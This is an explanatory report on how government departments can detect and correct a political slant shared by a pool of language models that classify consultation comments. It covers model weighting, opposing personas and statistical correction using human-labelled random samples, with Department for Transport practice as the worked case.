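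The letter was one of 40 comments that the annotator and the models labelled separately and then reconsidered after seeing other labels. The annotator changed 21 labels, and 9 of the new ones included an idea that neither the annotator nor the models had suggested in the first round. This shows that a pool of four models can miss readings that a person finds reasonable, but a single annotator is not enough to prove that people read comments better than models do.

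Disagreement between the models is still useful for choosing which comments officials should read. The models gave different labels for support or opposition on 80 of the 1,260 comments when they used their own wording, and an official could read all 80. The errors that all four models share are among the other 1,180, so finding them means reading some of those comments too.

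## What can be done when the members share a slant

Comparing the models doesn't reveal a slant they all share, so any remedy needs information from outside the pool. Remedies differ in how much a department must know about the slant beforehand. To choose weights, it has to know how far and in which direction each model errs on the issue. To give models opposing political instructions, it needs to know only the direction. It can measure the slant in advance by testing the pool on comments whose mix of views is already known. A department that knows nothing about the slant can still correct a total by having people read a random sample of the comments.

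### Unequal weights and counterweights

Suppose that in the rent consultation model P has a slant of +30 points and model Q has a slant of −10 (+0.3 and −0.1 as fractions). Their simple average is +10. If the department gives P a quarter of the weight and Q three quarters, the slants cancel:

> ¼ × 30 + ¾ × (−10) = 7.5 − 7.5 = 0

When two models slant to opposite sides of the benchmark, each one's weight is proportional to the size of the other's slant, so the less slanted model counts for more. But these weights are right only for the issue used to measure the slants. Here are the same two models on rents and on a second issue.

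| | Rents | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | +30 | +10 |
| Model Q | −10 | +20 |
| Equal weights | +10 | +15 |
| One quarter P, three quarters Q | 0 | +17.5 |

On sentencing, Q leans further left than P, so the weights that worked perfectly on rents do worse than equal weights.

Measuring the models' average slant over many issues doesn't solve this. Suppose a pool has a slant of +5 on each of ten topics. The department finds a counterweight that also has a slant of +5 on eight topics, but −45 on migration and crime, so its average is −5. Mixing the two half and half brings the average over the ten topics to zero, but the slant is still +5 on eight topics and is now −20 on migration and crime. The average size of the slant has risen from 5 points to 8. Grok, which differed from the other models in the Swedish study mostly on migration, crime and gender, could easily be a counterweight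 of this kind.

If all the members slant the same way, no set of positive weights can bring the pool to zero. With slants of +30 and +10, the department does best by using the second model alone. This may be why the learned weights in the headline experiment reduced the ethnicity bias without removing it. Negative weights could in theory go further, since 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 is zero, but they rely heavily on the gap between the two models staying the same, and they magnify everything else that differs between them. If each model's slant varies independently by 10 points from one consultation to the next, a simple average of the two varies by about 7 points and this combination by about 16.

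### Choosing weights and choosing the centre

Someone has to choose the point that the weights balance around, and critics can fairly call that choice political. If a department weights its models so that their average answer on rent caps matches a national survey, it has made the survey the centre. Fisher and colleagues' argument that the political spectrum has no neutral point applies to weights as well as to single models. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), their Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research, draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's observation that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes approximating it. But the department still needs a reference point to judge whether one set of weights is more neutral than another.

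For citizen input, the models' weights can be set by reference to the comments themselves. If 60 people support a rent cap and 40 oppose it, the right weights are those that bring the pooled count closest to 60 and 40. A model with strong opinions might even get most of the weight if it reads comments accurately.

Weighting resolves the objection for counts but only partly for summaries. A weighted summary may give each side balanced space and still favour one side's wording, so a department would have to decide whether space or wording matters more. An official who adjusts the weights after seeing the results could also choose ones that give a convenient answer. The department can prevent this by publishing the weights, and the test that produced them, before the consultation closes.

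### Models told to take sides

When no available model leans the other way, a department could try to create one with a prompt. It might tell some models to read the comments as a committed left-winger would and others as a committed right-winger would, then combine the results.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested how political personas affect the answers of seven models from different developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered a 70-item political questionnaire with no persona and then under 12 personas, which covered four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths. With ten repetitions, this produced 63,700 answers.

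The models readily adopted the personas they were given. The persona explained about 88 per cent of the variation in scores on economic questions and 93 per cent on social questions, while the choice of model explained less than 3 per cent. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers wrote the personas to span the political range. But the choice of model would have explained more if some models had refused to play a role, and none refused to any great extent. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, all seven models crossed the midpoint between liberty and authority. A department can therefore prompt a model to offset a shared slant, at least for opinion questions.

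A panel of such readers is less varied than its list of developers suggests. For each item, Bućan and colleagues calculated how far a persona moved a model's average answer from its usual one. They then checked whether the same items moved most in different models, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two models order the items identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows this correlation averaged over all pairs of models for the strongest personas, and the last column applies Kish's formula to those averages.

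| Persona | Mean correlation | Effective number of models (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Authoritarian | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Economic left | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| Libertarian | 0.66 | 1.4 |

When the researchers shuffled the items at random, the average correlation almost never exceeded 0.05. Under the authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the items.

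The effective numbers are probably too low, because some of this agreement comes from models playing the assigned persona correctly. Any model playing an economic left-winger, for example, should change its answers more on taxes than on foreign policy. Even so, seven "right-wing readers" from seven companies appear to be mostly the same reader. A department that wants opposing views would gain more from writing several different right-wing personas than from giving one persona to more models.

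Milder personas left the models more distinct, with average correlations of 0.34 to 0.46. Some of that difference may be noise, because random variation between answers hides small shifts more than large ones. A milder persona also moves a model less, so it may not offset a large slant.

Opposing personas moved the models to roughly opposite positions. On an economic scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left), the strong left persona brought models to within about 8 points of the left end on average, and the strong right persona to within about 11 points of the right end. The average of the two would be about 52, close to the middle. The strong right persona shifted the models further because six of the seven started on the economic left.

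However, a consultation should aim to record comments accurately, not to balance in the middle of a questionnaire. In an extreme case, a reader who ardently supports rent caps records 90 of every 100 comments as supportive, and a reader who ardently opposes them records 10, whatever the comments say. Their average is always 50, so if 80 of the 100 people support the cap, the panel understates support by 30 points. Averaging the two readers cancels their slants but also loses most of the information in the comments. Bućan and colleagues measured the opinions that models express in character, not how those models read other people's comments, so nobody knows how close real persona readers would come to this extreme.

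Personas also affect models' answers on topics the personas don't mention. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the models personas that combined an economic position with a view on government authority but didn't mention social questions. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved every model into the traditional half of the social scale. When the researchers asked for economic and social positions together, all seven models came closer to the usual combinations (left and progressive, or right and traditional) than to the unusual ones. This could partly reflect how the questionnaire scores its items. But many people want higher public spending and less immigration, or lower taxes and liberal drug laws, and a panel of one "left" and one "right" reader may represent neither group well.

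Opposing personas seem better suited to finding arguments than to counting people. A model given a landlord's point of view might find an objection that the other models missed. An official can check any argument it lists against the comment it came from, but can't check its counts that way.

### Testing the pool on comments with a known mix

A department can measure the slant before the consultation by giving the pool comments whose split between support and opposition it already knows. Past consultations are a good source if they included a tick-box question, such as "Do you support this proposal?", because respondents have labelled their own comments. The department can draw 50 supporting and 50 opposing comments, or 60 and 40, and compare the pool's results with the true split.

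One such test can't separate political slant from other errors, so the department should also run the side-swapping test described earlier, in which every comment takes the opposite position. If a plus sign always means an error in the left's favour, the two results separate neatly:

> political part = (error on original + error on swapped) / 2
>
> other part = (error on original − error on swapped) / 2

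The other part could come from, for example, a preference for the standard wording of a campaign letter. Hypothetical results for three models show why the distinction matters.

| | Original | Swapped | Political part | Other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +12 | +4 | +8 | +4 |
| Model B | +9 | −5 | +2 | +7 |
| Model C | +3 | −11 | −4 | +7 |
| Average of the three | +8 | −4 | +2 | +6 |

A and C partly offset each other, and most of the pool's 8-point error comes from something else that all three models share. Because all three seem to lean left on the original set alone, the department might add a right-leaning model to balance them. That would push the pool too far right in any consultation where the campaign letters came from the right.

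The department has to run the test on the pool's final output as well as on each member, because a vote or a merged summary can increase or reduce the members' slant.

Detecting a small slant requires a large test set. If a pool mislabels 10 per cent of comments, a test with 200 comments measures its net error to within about 4 points either way, and a test with 1,000 to within about 2. The test comments should also come from people. The Department for Transport cites an evaluation in which 20 models were much better at finding themes in text written by a language model than in text written by people. A department that had a model write all its test comments could therefore underestimate the pool's errors. The swapped versions carry some of the same risk unless people write or at least check them.

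The closest published test of this kind is the Department for Transport's check for demographic bias. It used answers to three questions from about 1,200 people whose age, education, ethnicity and other characteristics were known. For each answer, analysts scored how well the tool's themes matched those assigned by people, then checked whether the scores varied with the respondents' characteristics. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation in scores. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the tool was less accurate for some groups, but the department's evaluation found no consistent pattern. A political version would need to record which side each respondent took and measure which side each error favoured, because an accuracy score would fall whether the tool falsely reported support or opposition.

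Test results have the same weakness as weights, since they cover only the issues tested. A pool that processed comments on rents fairly last year might not do the same with comments on a plan to house asylum seekers. The department can reduce this risk by testing on several topics, but can't remove it without looking at the comments it has received.

### Correcting the totals with a sample that people read

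The most dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of the comments. The department compares their labels with the pool's labels for the same comments, then subtracts the average difference from the pool's overall figure.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general version of this method. To estimate a share, label each comment 1 if it supports the plan and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

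> corrected share = pool's share − average of (pool's label − human label) in the sample

They call the correction the rectifier. For simple averages, as they point out, survey statisticians already knew the method as the difference estimator.

Suppose the pool classifies 62 per cent of 2,000 comments as supporting a plan. Officials read 200 of the comments, chosen at random, and find that the pool wrongly counted 20 as supportive and missed 6 supportive ones. It therefore overcounted support by 14 out of 200, or 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 55 per cent.

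Another random sample would have given a slightly different correction, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The difference between the two labels is +1 for 20 comments, −1 for 6 and 0 for the other 174. Its variance is 26/200 − 0.07², or about 0.125, and the usual 95 per cent margin is:

> 1.96 × √(0.125 / 200) = 0.049

The corrected share is 55 per cent, give or take about 5 points. If the officials had ignored the pool and used only their own 200 labels, the margin would have been about 7 points. They would have had to read nearly twice as many comments to reduce it to 5.

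### Why it works on a common slant

A larger pool wouldn't have helped in this example if all its members misread polite objections as support. The rectifier compares the pool with human readers, so it detects the error even when the models all agree. Nobody has to know which way the pool leans, why, or whether it leans the same way on every type of comment. The sample only has to be random and come from the same consultation.

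Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for social scientists who label documents with language models. They count an average over several models as just another imperfect set of labels that needs correcting. Their method gives each comment an adjusted label:

> adjusted label = pool's label + (human label − pool's label) / chance of being sampled

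The second part applies only to comments that someone has read. If the officials read one comment in ten, an objection that the pool took for support gets an adjusted label of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1, which is −9. That makes no sense for a single comment but works for the total. For every such mistake in the sample there are about nine more that nobody has read, each still counted as 1, and nine 1s plus one −9 make zero. In the worked example, the 20 false supporters take 200 off the pool's count of 1,240 and the 6 missed ones add 60, which leaves 1,100, or 55 per cent of 2,000. (The full method also uses the human labels to improve the predictions before correcting them.)

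This version lets the chance of being sampled differ between comments, as long as it is known and never zero. For example, officials could read all 80 comments on food benefits where the models disagreed about support or opposition, plus a random 118 of the other 1,180, and count each error among the 118 ten times.

A better pool still makes the result more precise. If the pool in the example had wrongly counted only 10 comments as support and missed 3, the margin would have been 3.5 points instead of 5. Pooling can therefore reduce the scattered errors, while the human sample removes the slant that the members share.

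A department can also choose how much to rely on the pool without moving the result towards one side. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that multiplies the pool's labels by an adjustable weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the method above, and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, however slanted the pool is, and a well-chosen one makes the estimate at least as precise as human labels alone. This weight affects only the margin of error, unlike the weights on P and Q, which determined where the centre was.

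### How well it has worked, and what it costs

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 sets of texts that people had already labelled. For each set, they used 100 human labels and a language model from 2023 to estimate the share of texts in each category. The table gives three of the results. All figures except accuracy are in percentage points, and "typical error" is the root mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation.

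| | Misinformation | Emotion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (%) | 77.6 | 70.3 | 56.6 |
| Bias without correction | 9.0 | 2.0 | 34.8 |
| Bias after correction | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Typical error: model alone | 9.2 | 2.9 | 34.9 |
| Typical error: 100 human labels alone | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Typical error: corrected model | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias in each case, but it didn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. For toxicity, the model was so inaccurate that it added almost nothing to the human labels. For emotion, the model's bias was only 2 points, which was smaller than the random error from using 100 labels. In the worked example, the correction has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it should help if the pool's slant is larger than about that and may do harm if it is smaller.

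The staff time needed to label a sample of comments depends mainly on how precise the department wants to be, and hardly at all on the size of the consultation. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reports that a single Department for Transport consultation can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses. A random sample of 200 gives about the same margin of error for a consultation of that size as for one with 2,000 responses. Halving the margin takes four times as many comments, and each question needs its own sample. The department's officials took between one and five hours per 100 responses to review the tool's themes. At that rate, 200 responses to each of 19 questions, the number in one of the department's exercises, would take between 38 and 190 hours. Labelling comments is a different task from reviewing themes, so this is only a rough guide.

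The method corrects totals but doesn't show which of the unread comments the pool got wrong. It also works poorly for rare concerns. If 2 per cent of people raise a concern and the pool misses half of them, the corrected estimate from 200 comments will be about 2 per cent, give or take 1.4 points. The method can't directly correct the wording of a summary, but the department can give the corrected figures to the person or model writing it.

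The officials must also keep the sample separate from any work on the prompts. If they adjust the prompt until the pool reads those 200 comments correctly, the rectifier will be close to zero, but the pool may still misread the other 1,800.

### Human readers lean too

The corrected figure of 55 per cent is an estimate of what the officials would have found if they had read all 2,000 comments. If they also mistake some polite objections for support, and the true figure is 52, the corrected figure will be 3 points too high. Reading more comments would only make the department more certain of the wrong figure. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels.

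Such mistakes could well happen, because people often disagree about how to label comments. A UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, compares Consult with two groups of experts who assigned themes to the same responses. The groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time, while Consult agreed with one or both almost 83 per cent of the time. The comparison favours Consult, since it could match either group, but the 55 per cent figure shows how often experts can disagree. Deciding whether a comment supports a plan is probably easier than choosing the comment's themes.

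Two officials from the same team could also share a slant, and averaging their labels would keep it. A department could instead ask people with opposing views on the plan to label the same sample separately. If a supporter counts 114 of the 200 comments as supportive and an opponent counts 106, the corrected shares are 57 and 53 per cent. Publishing both figures would show the public how much the result depends on who labels the comments.

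The readers should also label the comments before they see the pool's answers. When analysts at the Department for Transport edited the tool's labels, the final version matched the original with an F1 score of 0.93. When people labelled responses independently, the score was 0.75. The tests used different responses, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. But if readers tend to accept the labels they are shown, the rectifier will be too small.

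A tick-box question avoids much of this problem. If everyone who comments also ticks a box to show whether they support the plan, the department can count the answers without a model or an official judging which side anyone is on. It would then need the human sample only for the reasons people give.

### Human review at the Department for Transport

The Department for Transport puts most of its human effort into the list of themes. When officials compare the tool's list with their random sample of responses, they can remove, reword, merge or split themes and add any the tool missed.

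The officials can use a calculator to decide how many responses to read. The department built it by simulating 200,000 consultations and recording how often a sample of a given size contained the main themes. For 5,000 responses and 15 expected themes, each appearing in at least 5 per cent of responses, it recommends starting with 120. If the officials are still finding new themes after that, they read on until no new ones appear. This protects against all the models missing a common theme, as long as the officials recognise it.

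A formal human check of the labels the tool then assigns to responses is optional. The department accepts some error at this stage because it thinks a consultation is valuable mostly for its arguments, and the people who respond don't represent the public. Officials read more responses when they choose quotations for the report, but those aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to correct the figures.

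The model that the department tested assigned near-total confidence to every label, including those that human reviewers rejected. The department had hoped to use the models' confidence to identify doubtful labels. It has also suggested using disagreement within the pool to direct officials to difficult responses.

The tool shows users a 95 per cent interval around each theme's share, which it calculates by drawing 1,000 new samples from the labelled responses and recording how much the share varies. The Department for Transport states that these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from having one set of respondents rather than another. They do not account for errors in the labels. For the pool that reported 62 per cent support among 2,000 comments, such an interval would run from about 60 to 64 per cent and exclude the corrected figure of 55. With 100,000 comments and the same slant,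 the interval would be less than one percentage point wide and still centred on 62.

The department already has most of what it needs to correct the shares. In its live trials, social researchers checked the tool's labels on random samples of 100 or 120 responses for each of seven questions, and the department used the results to score the tool's accuracy. If the researchers labelled the responses without seeing the tool's answers, the department could also use these samples to measure how far the tool over- or undercounts each theme, and subtract that error from the published figures.
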